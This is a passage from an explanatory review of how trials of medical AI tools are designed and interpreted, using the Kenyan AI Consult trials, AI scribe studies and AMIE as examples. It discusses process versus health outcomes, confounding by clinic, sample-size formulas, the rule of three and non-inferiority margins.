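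The researchers also checked whether specialists had simply adopted PreA's suggestions. They showed the reports on patients' phones to make copying harder, then trained a program to distinguish specialists' notes on PreA patients from those on the control group. The program did little better than chance. Tao and colleagues take this as compelling evidence that specialists did not just copy the AI. Basu considers this evidence weaker than a direct record of when doctors accepted, changed or rejected a suggestion.

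The specialists' answers support Basu's caution. Of the 72 who found PreA useful for making decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features. The suggestions may mostly have confirmed what these specialists already thought. The notes may also have been too brief to show any influence, since many had blank sections. PreA's diagnoses agreed with the specialist's in 67% of the cases the researchers checked, and in most of the rest, the notes had no diagnosis to compare.

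The trial gives much stronger evidence than the AMIE study about how a chatbot fits into a busy hospital, because it has a randomised control group and about 20 times as many patients. It did not measure harm to patients or check PreA's diagnoses against an independent standard, so the AMIE study is more informative about whether the chatbot's diagnoses are right.

### What CONSORT-AI requires

CONSORT is the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. CONSORT-AI, an extension published in 2020, adds 14 items for trials of AI systems. It applies to a later stage of testing than DECIDE-AI but shares several of its requirements, such as reporting the system's version and how its output contributed to decisions.

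Under CONSORT-AI, researchers must also state what skills the system's users needed and how missing or poor-quality input was handled. For a chatbot, that includes what happened when a patient gave confused answers or stopped halfway. Researchers must also say whether others can access the system or its code.

Another item is an analysis of the system's errors, or an explanation of why the trial did not include one. Tao and colleagues compared PreA's reports with specialists' notes, but they decided to do so after the trial. Basu wants future trials to plan such checks from the start and to count how often a chatbot omits an important finding, invents one or leads a doctor towards the wrong diagnosis.

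CONSORT-AI came out two years before ChatGPT and has no item about the instructions that developers give an LLM. In the Fitbit study, changing only those instructions made a large difference to accuracy. A trial can also follow the whole checklist and use a weak comparator, because the checklist covers how researchers report a trial rather than which control they choose. Druart and colleagues see the same gap in CONSORT-EHEALTH, a related checklist for digital health. They plan to review the controls in every eligible study of a patient-facing LLM chatbot since January 2023 and check whether trials with weaker controls are more likely to report a benefit.

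## Which outcomes count for patients and clinicians

Advice can only improve a patient's health through a series of steps. The system gives advice, the patient or clinician decides what to do, the patient receives care, and the care affects the patient's health. Researchers can measure each step.

| Link | What researchers can measure | For the sudden headache |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | How often it is correct and safe | Whether the chatbot says to go to hospital |
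| Decision | Whether the patient or clinician follows it | Whether the person decides to go |
| Care | Visits, tests, prescriptions and notes | How soon a doctor orders a brain scan |
| Health | Symptoms, complications and death | Whether the person survives without disability |

The first three rows contain process measures, and the last contains patient outcomes. A gain at one step can disappear at the next, as in the Oxford experiment, when participants left out correct suggestions that the chatbot had made. At Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, researchers measured how one AI tool used with real patients affected both their care and their health.

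### Fewer errors in the records

Only clinicians see the tool, AI Consult. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a one-year supervised internship. As the officer fills in the patient's record, GPT-4o checks the entries and returns a green, yellow or red rating. Green means no concerns, and yellow means there is advice the officer can choose to open. A red alert pops up, and the officer has to acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the decision unchanged.

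In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without it across 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who had not been told about the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that the raters still found treatment errors in about 49% of visits with the tool, compared with about 57% without it.

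The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement between pairs of physicians ranged from 0.22 to 0.29. Such random disagreement tends to hide a difference between groups rather than create one.

A bigger problem is that the raters saw only the written record. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and the largest fall in errors, 32%, was in history-taking. A clinician who asked about a symptom without writing down the answer could look careless, so part of the improvement may be in record-keeping. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

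Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit, but only about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients who didn't answer may have fared differently.

### The trial of treatment failure

A randomised trial of AI Consult began at Penda four days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 facilities to work with or without the tool, as they report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a patient coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death.

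Research assistants called patients on days 3 and 14 and lost touch with only 90 of the 9,691 who enrolled. Two physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

In a review of 2,000 visits, the records were again better with AI Consult. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36), and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high (1.25 to 2.34). But treatment failure did not differ significantly between the groups. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for the facility and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 0.55 to 1.08).

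### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw rates slightly favour the control group, while the adjusted ratio favours the AI. Both can be correct because the two groups were distributed differently across the facilities. The Zimmerman facility supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's, while Pipeline supplied 2% of the AI group's and 13% of the control group's.

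An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result. Treatment fails more often at the first clinic, perhaps because its patients are sicker.

| Treatment failures | With the AI | Without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| First clinic | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Second clinic | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 16 of 1,600 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 38 of 2,000 (1.9%) | 32 of 2,000 (1.6%) |

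The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because more of its patients attended the clinic where treatment often fails. An adjusted analysis is fairer because it mainly compares patients within the same clinic. It also accounts for differences between clinical officers, since a few busy officers with many failures could otherwise dominate a group's raw rate.

The trial's estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 facilities, which fits this explanation. This is weaker support than 14 independent results in its favour would be, because the statistical model pulls each facility's estimate towards the average. The trial also had only 196 treatment failures, about two per officer, so even a good adjustment leaves a lot of uncertainty.

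Penda reduced this problem in the earlier study by splitting the clinicians within each clinic. Future trials could do the same, which would make readers less reliant on the adjustment.

### Better notes without clearly better health

The trial result may mean that AI Consult has no effect on patients' health, that its benefit is too small for this trial to detect, or that its advice is good but too rarely followed.

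If the tool has no effect on health, the better ratings must come mostly from better records. Some evidence supports this. The record system let officers copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so reviewers may partly have been rating GPT-4o's writing. Some decisions also did not measurably change. The odds ratio for correct antibiotic use was 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.55), and the trial found no difference in how officers diagnosed or treated high blood pressure. But few patients contributed to the antibiotic result, so the trial could have missed a useful improvement.

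The data are also consistent with a small benefit. The best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Almost 98% of the control group avoided treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. Many illnesses seen in primary care also clear up whatever the clinician does.

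The control group may also have benefited from the tool indirectly, which would be a form of contamination. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with AI Consult learned to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of their visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Some officers in the trial's control group may have kept these habits from using the tool in the earlier study, or picked them up from colleagues at the same clinic.

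The third reading is based on a review of 1,000 red alerts from the trial. An expert panel rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel judged 72% of the officers' responses unjustified.

Officers completely disregarded only 232 of the 1,000 alerts, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from officers who had followed the advice at least in part. The 72% figure is therefore not the share of good advice that officers ignored. The panel also judged from records, whereas an officer may have known that a drug was out of stock or that the patient could not pay for a test. One clinician told Korom and colleagues that the tool gave a red alert for injected medicine even when the notes explained that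 the patient was vomiting everything.

Even so, the earlier study suggests that the tool's benefit depends on whether clinicians act on its alerts. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits. The rate was similar in the other group, where Penda recorded the alerts but did not show them to clinicians. Penda then began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their colleagues. The unresolved share fell to about 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month (95% confidence interval −3% to 11%) and 13% afterwards. Penda had also fixed slow software and adjusted the alerts during the first month, so the coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

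Agweyu and colleagues used no such incentives because they wanted to know how the tool works in routine care, so their result is a fair guide for a clinic that simply switches it on. The most likely explanation seems to be that the tool had a small benefit, weakened by partial uptake, but the trial cannot rule out that it had no benefit. A further trial could test this explanation by randomly assigning some clinicians to the tool alone and others to the tool with coaching.

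### What carries over to patients' chatbots

A clinician had examined the patient and written the notes before AI Consult gave its advice, and could reject that advice. People who use a chatbot at home do not have this safeguard, so the trial's reassuring safety record is weak evidence about the safety of chatbots for patients. The size of the trial's effect does not apply to them either, because a chatbot might do more good for people who would otherwise get no help, or more harm to people who misunderstand it.

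The gap between better process and better health also applies to patient chatbots. Their developers report the quality of replies, but a reply has to go through at least as many steps as an alert in a clinic before it can affect anyone's health. Researchers would learn more from a chatbot trial if they recorded each step, as the Kenyan researchers did. If health did not improve, they could then see whether the advice was poor, people ignored it, or people followed it but could not get care.

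### Time and workload for clinicians

A tool that doesn't improve patients' health may still be worth having if it makes clinicians' work easier. AI Consult probably does not save time. In the first study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the difference was greatest in visits where the tool gave many responses. In the trial, where nobody pressed officers to resolve alerts, the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

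All 36 clinicians in the AI group who answered Korom and colleagues' survey said the AI had improved the quality of their care, and 75% called the effect substantial, but more than a third of the group did not respond. Clinicians can see when an alert corrects a prescription, but they rarely learn whether the patient would have recovered without the correction.

Most research on time and workload concerns AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a randomised trial of two scribes with 238 US physicians. Those assigned to Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Those assigned to Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet the DAX group improved by 40 points relative to the control group on a workload questionnaire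 scored from 0 to 400, and the Nabla group improved by 32.

DAX users may have felt less burdened because they could look at the patient instead of the keyboard. They also knew they had a new tool, which could have made their questionnaire answers more favourable. Questionnaires and time logs measure different things, so a hospital that wants to know whether doctors can see more patients needs the logs.

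Physicians in that trial used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, which probably reduced the average effect. A larger, non-randomised study suggests the same. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* compares more than 1,800 clinicians with scribes to 6,770 without them. Scribes were associated with 16 minutes less documentation a day. The reduction was three times as large for clinicians who used them in more than half of their visits, but only 32% did so, and the software may have suited these clinicians best. Time spent on records outside working hours did not differ significantly between clinicians with and without scribes.

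In a second randomised trial, ambient AI scribes saved clinicians 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day and reduced exhaustion, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days in a study of 263 clinicians. The study had no control group, so some of the fall may have happened anyway, just as symptoms eased among people on Therabot's waiting list.

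The evidence supports modest time savings and a somewhat clearer drop in perceived workload. These findings do not extend to medical AI in general. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, found very low-certainty evidence for imaging and decision-support tools. In single studies, an imaging tool and a sepsis alert system increased clinicians' workload.

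### Checking and editing drafts

AI tools can also shift clinicians' work from writing notes to checking them. The review *Evidence on artificial intelligence-assisted clinical documentation and healthcare workers' emotional wellbeing* describes clinicians correcting inaccuracies, looking for omissions and restructuring notes. Measuring only writing time would miss much of this work.

In a Dutch hospital study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians used the draft as a starting point for 58% of messages. Those who kept a substantial part of the draft wrote their replies faster, but clinicians spent longer reading before they acted, and the total time was about the same.

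Clinicians at a New York health system used 19.4% of drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that clinicians never answered. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message. With four unanswered messages for each answered one, spending five seconds glancing at each unnecessary draft would cancel that saving.

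Comparing messages answered with and without a draft can mislead too. *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) summarises a study in which clinicians replied faster when they used a draft, but adopting the tool was associated with slower replies. After-hours work did not fall. Clinicians may use drafts mainly for simple messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway. To learn whether the tool saves time, researchers would have to compare all messages from clinicians who have it with all messages from those who don't, preferably after assigning the tool at random.

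*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study in which corrections to clinical interpretations took the most time per message, but corrections about scheduling took the most time in total because they were so frequent. A hospital might therefore save more time by connecting the drafting software to its appointment system than by buying a model with more medical knowledge.

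In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated in advance how much clinicians would need to edit LLM-drafted replies to patients. Expert clinicians wrote ideal replies to 300 real messages, and a program compared these with drafts from three small LLMs that a hospital could run itself. When the LLMs had no special training or instructions, only 7% of a draft's content matched the expert's reply on average, and the draft covered 26% of what the expert had written. The drafts were particularly poor at asking patients for more information.

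These percentages probably overstate the editing work, because a clinician might send a good reply even if they would have written it differently. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) says the team still has to measure how long doctors spend editing.

Speed is also a poor goal if decisions get worse. Physicians in the trial of two scribes reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", and an error in a note can affect the next doctor's decision. In the GPT-4 trial on patient management, physicians made better decisions but took longer, as clinicians did in the first Penda study. Korom and colleagues found fewer treatment errors with AI Consult even among visits of similar length, which suggests the extra time was not the only reason for the improvement. Researchers should report time and decision quality together so hospitals can judge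 whether better decisions are worth the extra time.

### Whether patients seek care in time

For a patient-facing chatbot, the decision that matters most is often whether to see a clinician. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that studies of chatbot advice relied largely on what people said they would do rather than on what they did. Someone who intends to go to hospital may not go, for example because they fall asleep or cannot find childcare.

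Cotte, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) examined what care patients intended to seek after an AI symptom assessment and what care they actually sought. Xi reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (2026) that patients became less uncertain and used care more appropriately. Several members of Cotte's team work for the company that makes the Ada app. People also change their plans because their symptoms change, so only a randomised comparison can show how much of the change is due to the software.

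Researchers cannot tell whether a chatbot helps patients by counting doctor visits alone, because it can help by prompting a needed visit or preventing an unnecessary one. In interviews for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, some people who tended to delay care said that AI had persuaded them to get help, while some anxious people said it had calmed them. If both effects were equally common, the total number of visits would not change. Researchers also need to establish who needed care, for example by having doctors review each case afterwards without seeing the chatbot's advice.

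Harm from delay is harder to measure. For the headache, researchers would have to record when the pain began, when the chatbot replied and when the person reached hospital. If they recorded only whether the person eventually went, an hour's delay and a day's delay would count as the same result, even though a burst blood vessel can bleed again during the extra hours.

Testing on past mistakes is a safer way to start. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* describes a study based on real cases in which patients were harmed in connection with triage. Using these cases focuses the test on situations where bad advice can do serious harm. Seven physicians played the patients and entered the symptoms into a symptom checker without knowing where the cases came from. But when a case did not say how the symptoms began, the physicians had to assume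 a sudden onset. A real patient with a headache might never mention that it began suddenly, and the software would then have less evidence of a bleed.

### Reported health and differences between groups

Patients can report things that records miss, such as pain or whether they can work, but their reports are less useful for judging whether the treatment was right. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients whose medicines a physician judged inappropriate went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. The first group may have been content because they got the medicine they wanted. If a tool stopped clinicians from prescribing unnecessary antibiotics, more patients might go elsewhere, and a trial that counted those visits as failures would rate the better care as worse.

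In the Kenyan trial, patients in both groups were equally satisfied, with a median score of 4. This suggests that the tool did not worsen patients' experience of the consultation, but they could not easily have noticed whether it led to a better choice of drug.

An average effect can also hide differences between groups of patients. The Kenyan trial found no sign that the effect depended on age, type of illness or time of visit, but with only 196 failures in total, it could have missed even large differences. Only 136 of the 9,347 patients analysed were over 55, whereas people over 55 sent 65% of the messages at the US hospital that Dartmouth's researchers studied. The trial therefore offers almost no evidence about the age group that might make up most of the users elsewhere.

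Including more older people would help only if the researchers also planned to analyse their results separately. The researchers would also need to do this for other groups likely to have different results, such as people who read poorly or cannot afford the recommended care. These people may get the same advice from a patient-facing chatbot as everyone else but be less able to act on it.

### When a process measure can stand in for health

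Agweyu and colleagues leave open which main outcome suits a tool that covers all of primary care. Deaths and hospital admissions matter most but are rare, and a measure tied to one disease misses most of what the tool does. They compromised on treatment failure, which was more common but gave a return visit for a persistent cough the same weight as a death. It also included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions, which are partly process measures.

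A process measure can replace a health outcome if good evidence already shows that changing the process changes health. One example is giving oxygen to a child whose blood oxygen is dangerously low. In the first Penda study, an infant with low oxygen died after AI Consult had recommended oxygen in several red alerts, which the clinician may never have seen. Researchers already know that such children should get oxygen, so they could count how many received it and how quickly instead of running a new trial with deaths as its outcome.

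An overall rating of a treatment plan is much less suitable. It combines decisions that could save a life with others that hardly matter, and a clinician can raise the rating by writing more. Korom and colleagues did show that the colour of AI Consult's final alert matched the physicians' ratings, with treatment errors found in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert on treatment and 34% of those that ended with a green one. This supports using the alerts to predict ratings, but neither measure has been shown to predict whether patients recover. To show that ratings do, researchers would need several trials in which larger improvements in ratings went with larger improvements in health.

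The measure should also be hard to improve without improving care. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the visits, its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. They acknowledge that clinicians may have learned to write notes that satisfy an LLM. Pharmacy records of which drugs the patient received would be harder to influence in this way.

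Some process measures matter even when the patient's health stays the same. Avoiding an unnecessary antibiotic may make no difference to a patient's recovery, but it saves money and slows the spread of resistant bacteria. In an analysis planned after the Kenyan trial, antibiotic costs were 15 US cents lower per patient with AI Consult (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 cents), while running the model cost about 4 cents. These figures exclude the cost of installing and maintaining the tool. The trial also did not show that officers prescribed antibiotics more appropriately, and they may have chosen cheaper ones instead.

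For the sudden headache, a trial could reasonably use the time a person with a brain bleed takes to reach hospital as a stand-in for survival, because doctors can prevent further bleeding only after the person arrives. The trial would also have to count the people with harmless headaches whom the chatbot sent to hospital.

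## How many patients a trial needs and what it can say about rare harm

Supervisors did not stop any of the 100 conversations in the AMIE clinic study. Brodeur and colleagues chose that number because the clinic could manage it and earlier studies with patient actors were about the same size, not to rule out a particular rate of harm. We can still calculate which rates the result rules out.

### The rule of three

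If π is the true share of conversations that would need a stop, the chance that n independent conversations all pass without one is (1 − π)ⁿ. For 100 conversations, that chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, if π is 1%, and about 5% if π is 3%. By the usual 95% standard, the study therefore rules out rates above about 3%, but it would often have had no stops even if one conversation in 100 needed one.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact upper limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For more than about 30 patients, this is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. With no events in 3,000 conversations, the limit is one in 1,000, and with none in 30,000 it is one in 10,000. Even that may not be low enough for a popular chatbot. If one in 10,000 of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT health questions each week were seriously harmed, that would be 30,000 people a week.

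The limit is the highest rate compatible with the data, and the true rate may be much lower. The limit is higher for any subgroup because the subgroup contains fewer patients. Only 38 of the patients in the AMIE analysis were known to be 50 or older, so the limit for them is about 8%. The researchers also changed the underlying model halfway through, and the limit for each model alone is about 6%.

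*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. The AMIE limit covers only stops, not lesser harms such as anxiety.

The rule also stops being useful when the bad events happen even without the treatment. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, the rule would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases, so they added comparison groups. Some chatbot users will likewise have strokes unrelated to the chatbot, so only a comparison can show whether it causes extra harm.

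### The size of a comparison

Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives a standard formula for comparing how often something happens in two groups of equal size:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

- n is the number of patients in each group.
- p₁ is the share expected to have the event without the AI, and p₂ is the share with it.
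- 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%.
- 0.84 sets the trial's power, the chance of detecting the expected difference if it is real, at 80%.

The part in square brackets reflects how much the results vary by chance. Suppose a trial aims to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%. The first part of the formula is 2.8² = 7.84, the bracketed part is about 0.0344, and the squared difference is 0.005² = 0.000025. The trial therefore needs about 10,800 patients per group.

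| Event | Without the AI | With the AI | Patients per group | Events expected in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2,300 | 70 |
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 1.5% | 10,800 | 380 |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.35% | 0.25% | 47,000 | 280 |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.35% | 0.28% | 100,000 | 630 |

The difference is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients needed (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018, *Statistical primer*). A trial with 80% power still has a one-in-five chance of missing a real effect of the expected size. Raising the power to 90% means replacing 0.84 with 1.28, which increases the number of patients per group from 10,800 to about 14,500. If researchers instead keep 80% power but expect to lose 10% of patients, they need to enrol 12,000 per group.

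Researchers have to guess p₂ before the trial, and if the guess is too optimistic, they will enroll too few patients. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult was designed to detect a halving of treatment failure, as in the first row of the table. If the tool's real effect is closer to the one in the second row, the trial needed several times as many patients.

Differences in serious events are even harder to detect. In that trial, 17 patients in the control group (roughly 0.4%) and 14 in the AI group (roughly 0.3%) died or were admitted to hospital. The last row of the table shows that with similar rates, and the AI preventing a fifth of serious events, a trial would need 200,000 patients in total. Agweyu and colleagues report simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events. The two figures are compatible, because 100,000 patients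 in total would be enough to detect the slightly larger effect in the third row.

The simulations used the trial's own results. Gan warns against calculating power after a trial this way, because the result adds little to the p-value. The Kenyan team had a better reason to do it, since they were considering whether to extend the trial, and decided against it. But an estimate based on 31 patients with serious events is an unreliable guide to how large the next trial should be.

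A trial needs many more participants when the emergency it studies is rare. In the earlier example of the sudden headache, 90% of people who needed emergency care reached hospital the same day with the chatbot and 85% without it. Detecting that difference takes about 680 such people per group, not 200. If only one caller in 100 had a dangerous headache, the researchers would have to enrol about 68,000 callers per group to find those 680.

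### The cost of randomising clinicians

The formula treats every patient as a separate piece of evidence. When a trial randomises clinicians, this is no longer true, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Researchers multiply the sample size by the design effect to make up for this:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average number of patients per clinician. ICC, the intracluster correlation coefficient, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between clinicians. An ICC of 0 means the results of one clinician's patients are no more alike than those of any other patients, and an ICC of 1 means all of one clinician's patients have the same result.

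The Kenyan trial enrolled about 94 patients per clinical officer. With an assumed intracluster correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 93 × 0.01, or 1.93. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would then take about 20,800 patients per group instead of 10,800.

Adding patients helps less and less if the number of clinicians stays the same. With an ICC of 0.01, 51 officers per group can never provide more information than 5,100 independent patients, however many patients each officer sees. The trial had 51 or 52 officers per group, so under this assumption it could not have reached the equivalent of 10,800 patients by running longer. It would have needed about 220 officers per group with 94 patients each.

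The ICC is uncertain. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5, which implies an ICC of about 0.006. For a trial in Norwegian general practice, *Practical health co-operation* gives a plausible range of 0.001 to 0.08. With 150 patients per cluster, the design effect would be between 1.15 and 12.9, so the trial could need anywhere from 15% more patients to about 13 times as many as one that randomizes patients individually.

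Randomising groups of patients rather than individuals may increase the required sample size less when the outcome is rare. *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance* cites coefficients between 0 and 0.00051 for maternal death, but warns that such estimates are unreliable. A trial of a patient-facing chatbot can often avoid this increase by randomising individual patients.

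### Showing that an AI is no worse

A health service might accept a chatbot that is no better than a nurse if it is cheaper or available at night. Researchers can use a non-inferiority trial to test whether the chatbot is worse than the nurse by less than a margin set in advance. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* writes this condition as C − T < M, where C is how well the control works, T is how well the tested service works and M is the margin. The whole confidence interval for C − T must be below M, not just the average difference.

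An ordinary trial that finds no significant difference does not meet this condition. In the Kenyan trial, the odds of death or hospital admission were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 70% lower to 94% higher. The paper's abstract calls the tool safe, but its discussion warns that the lack of a difference is not evidence of equal safety.

The upper end of the interval for treatment failure was 8% higher odds with the AI, which would be within a 20% margin. But the researchers had not set a margin, and anyone choosing one after seeing the results could pick one that the AI meets.

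*Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* describes the margin as the loss of effectiveness that is acceptable in return for the new treatment's other benefits. Choosing the margin is partly an ethical decision. Suppose a nurse helpline gets 90% of people with a brain bleed to hospital the same day. With a margin of 10 percentage points, a chatbot could pass even if it got only slightly more than 80% there, leaving almost twice as many at home. If the two services are in fact equally good, the trial needs about 140 people with bleeds per group with a 10-point margin and about 3,500 per group with a 2-point margin.

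A non-inferiority margin of 10 points can be reasonable when failure does less damage. The protocol in *A prospective single-masked, non-inferiority, parallel-group randomized controlled trial* uses this margin for a ChatGPT-based chatbot that helps patients prepare for a colonoscopy. If the bowel is not clean enough, staff can reschedule the examination.

*Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials* reports that there is no agreed method for setting a margin. Drug regulators generally recommend starting from past evidence of how much better the existing treatment is than a placebo. For the headache trial, researchers would need to know how much better the helpline is than no advice. Otherwise the margin could be so wide that a useless chatbot would pass. The European Medicines Agency also wants a clinical justification for the margin, and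 states in its guideline that no rule covers every situation.

The largest medical AI trial so far, MASAI, tested AI support for breast screening rather than a chatbot. It randomised 105,934 women in Sweden to screening with or without the AI (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*). The AI assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them find cancers. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are missed at screening and found before the next round.

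There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The margin was 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval had to stay below 1.20. It only just did, even though the trial was large and the result favoured the AI. The trial gives good evidence that the AI did not miss many more cancers while cutting radiologists' reading work by 44%. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

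A non-inferiority trial therefore also needs a very large number of patients to rule out rare harm. To show that an AI raises a serious event rate of 0.35% by less than a fifth, researchers would need about 112,000 patients per group, assuming the AI actually has no effect on the rate.

Contamination and poor uptake make it harder to show that an AI is better but easier to show that it is no worse, so a non-inferiority trial should report how much each group used AI. A claim of non-inferiority also applies only to the outcome measured. Palepu and colleagues call AMIE non-inferior to doctors in management reasoning based on specialists' ratings of simulated cases, which do not measure harm to patients.

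### What smaller or cheaper studies give up

Researchers need fewer patients if they enroll people at high risk. If 3.5% of patients had a serious event instead of 0.35%, detecting a one-fifth reduction would take about 9,800 patients per group instead of 100,000. This is practical because fifteen conditions account for more than half of serious diagnostic harm in the US, according to research cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*. But researchers would learn little about false alarms among the healthier people who make up most of a chatbot's users. They may also exclude the patients at highest risk. The Kenyan trial and the AMIE study both excluded people who needed emergency care at the start.

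A composite outcome counts several kinds of event together. In the Kenyan trial, the composite was treatment failure, which provided 196 events to analyse, compared with 31 patients who died or were admitted to hospital. But if an AI prevented 20 return visits and caused three deaths, the composite would improve. Researchers should therefore report each part separately, even though there will be too few deaths to draw conclusions from.

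A large trial costs less when it runs inside routine care. MASAI enrolled its participants in about 20 months through Sweden's screening programme. The Kenyan trial used the clinics' own record system and enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks, but at that pace 200,000 would take almost five years. The Kenyan researchers also phoned patients. A trial that relied only on one clinic's records would cost less but could miss a patient who went to another hospital or died at home. Live systems can also fail, as when a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the Kenyan control group access to AI Consult.

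Google and Included Health, a US virtual care provider, are planning a larger trial of conversational AI in routine care. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) describes a plan to recruit patients across the country and compare the AI with standard practice. The announcement gives no sample size, so it is not yet clear which harms the trial could detect.

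Pooling trials can also help, which Hickey and colleagues give as a reason to publish trials that are too small on their own. Bringing the limit down to one in 1,000 would take 30 studies like AMIE's, all without a stop. The pooled figure would be hard to interpret if the studies used different models, patients or definitions of harm. Trials without any events also cause a technical problem, because zero divided by zero is undefined. *Measuring the impact of zero-cases studies in evidence synthesis practice* proposes adding up to three imaginary cases (a number taken from the rule of three) to each group in such trials to see whether the overall conclusion changes.

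Stress tests simulate rare emergencies instead of waiting for them to occur. In *Intelligent virtual agents in psychotherapy*, two psychotherapists acted out 12 scenarios involving suicide risk or substance use with a GPT-4o-based avatar. Its replies were problematic in 29% of conversations and highly critical, the worst rating, in 12.5%. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, three clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations. They almost never faulted a chatbot for failing to notice possible risk. The next step was to establish whether the user was suicidal or in danger, and 53% of the ratings on this step marked the chatbot as potentially harmful for not doing so. A trial of ordinary patients might not have included enough suicidal people to reveal this failure.

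To estimate the rate of harm in use from the failure rate in a stress test, researchers would need to know how often the tested emergencies occur, how real people describe them and what those people do after a bad reply. Stress tests are therefore much more useful for finding dangers than for ruling them out.

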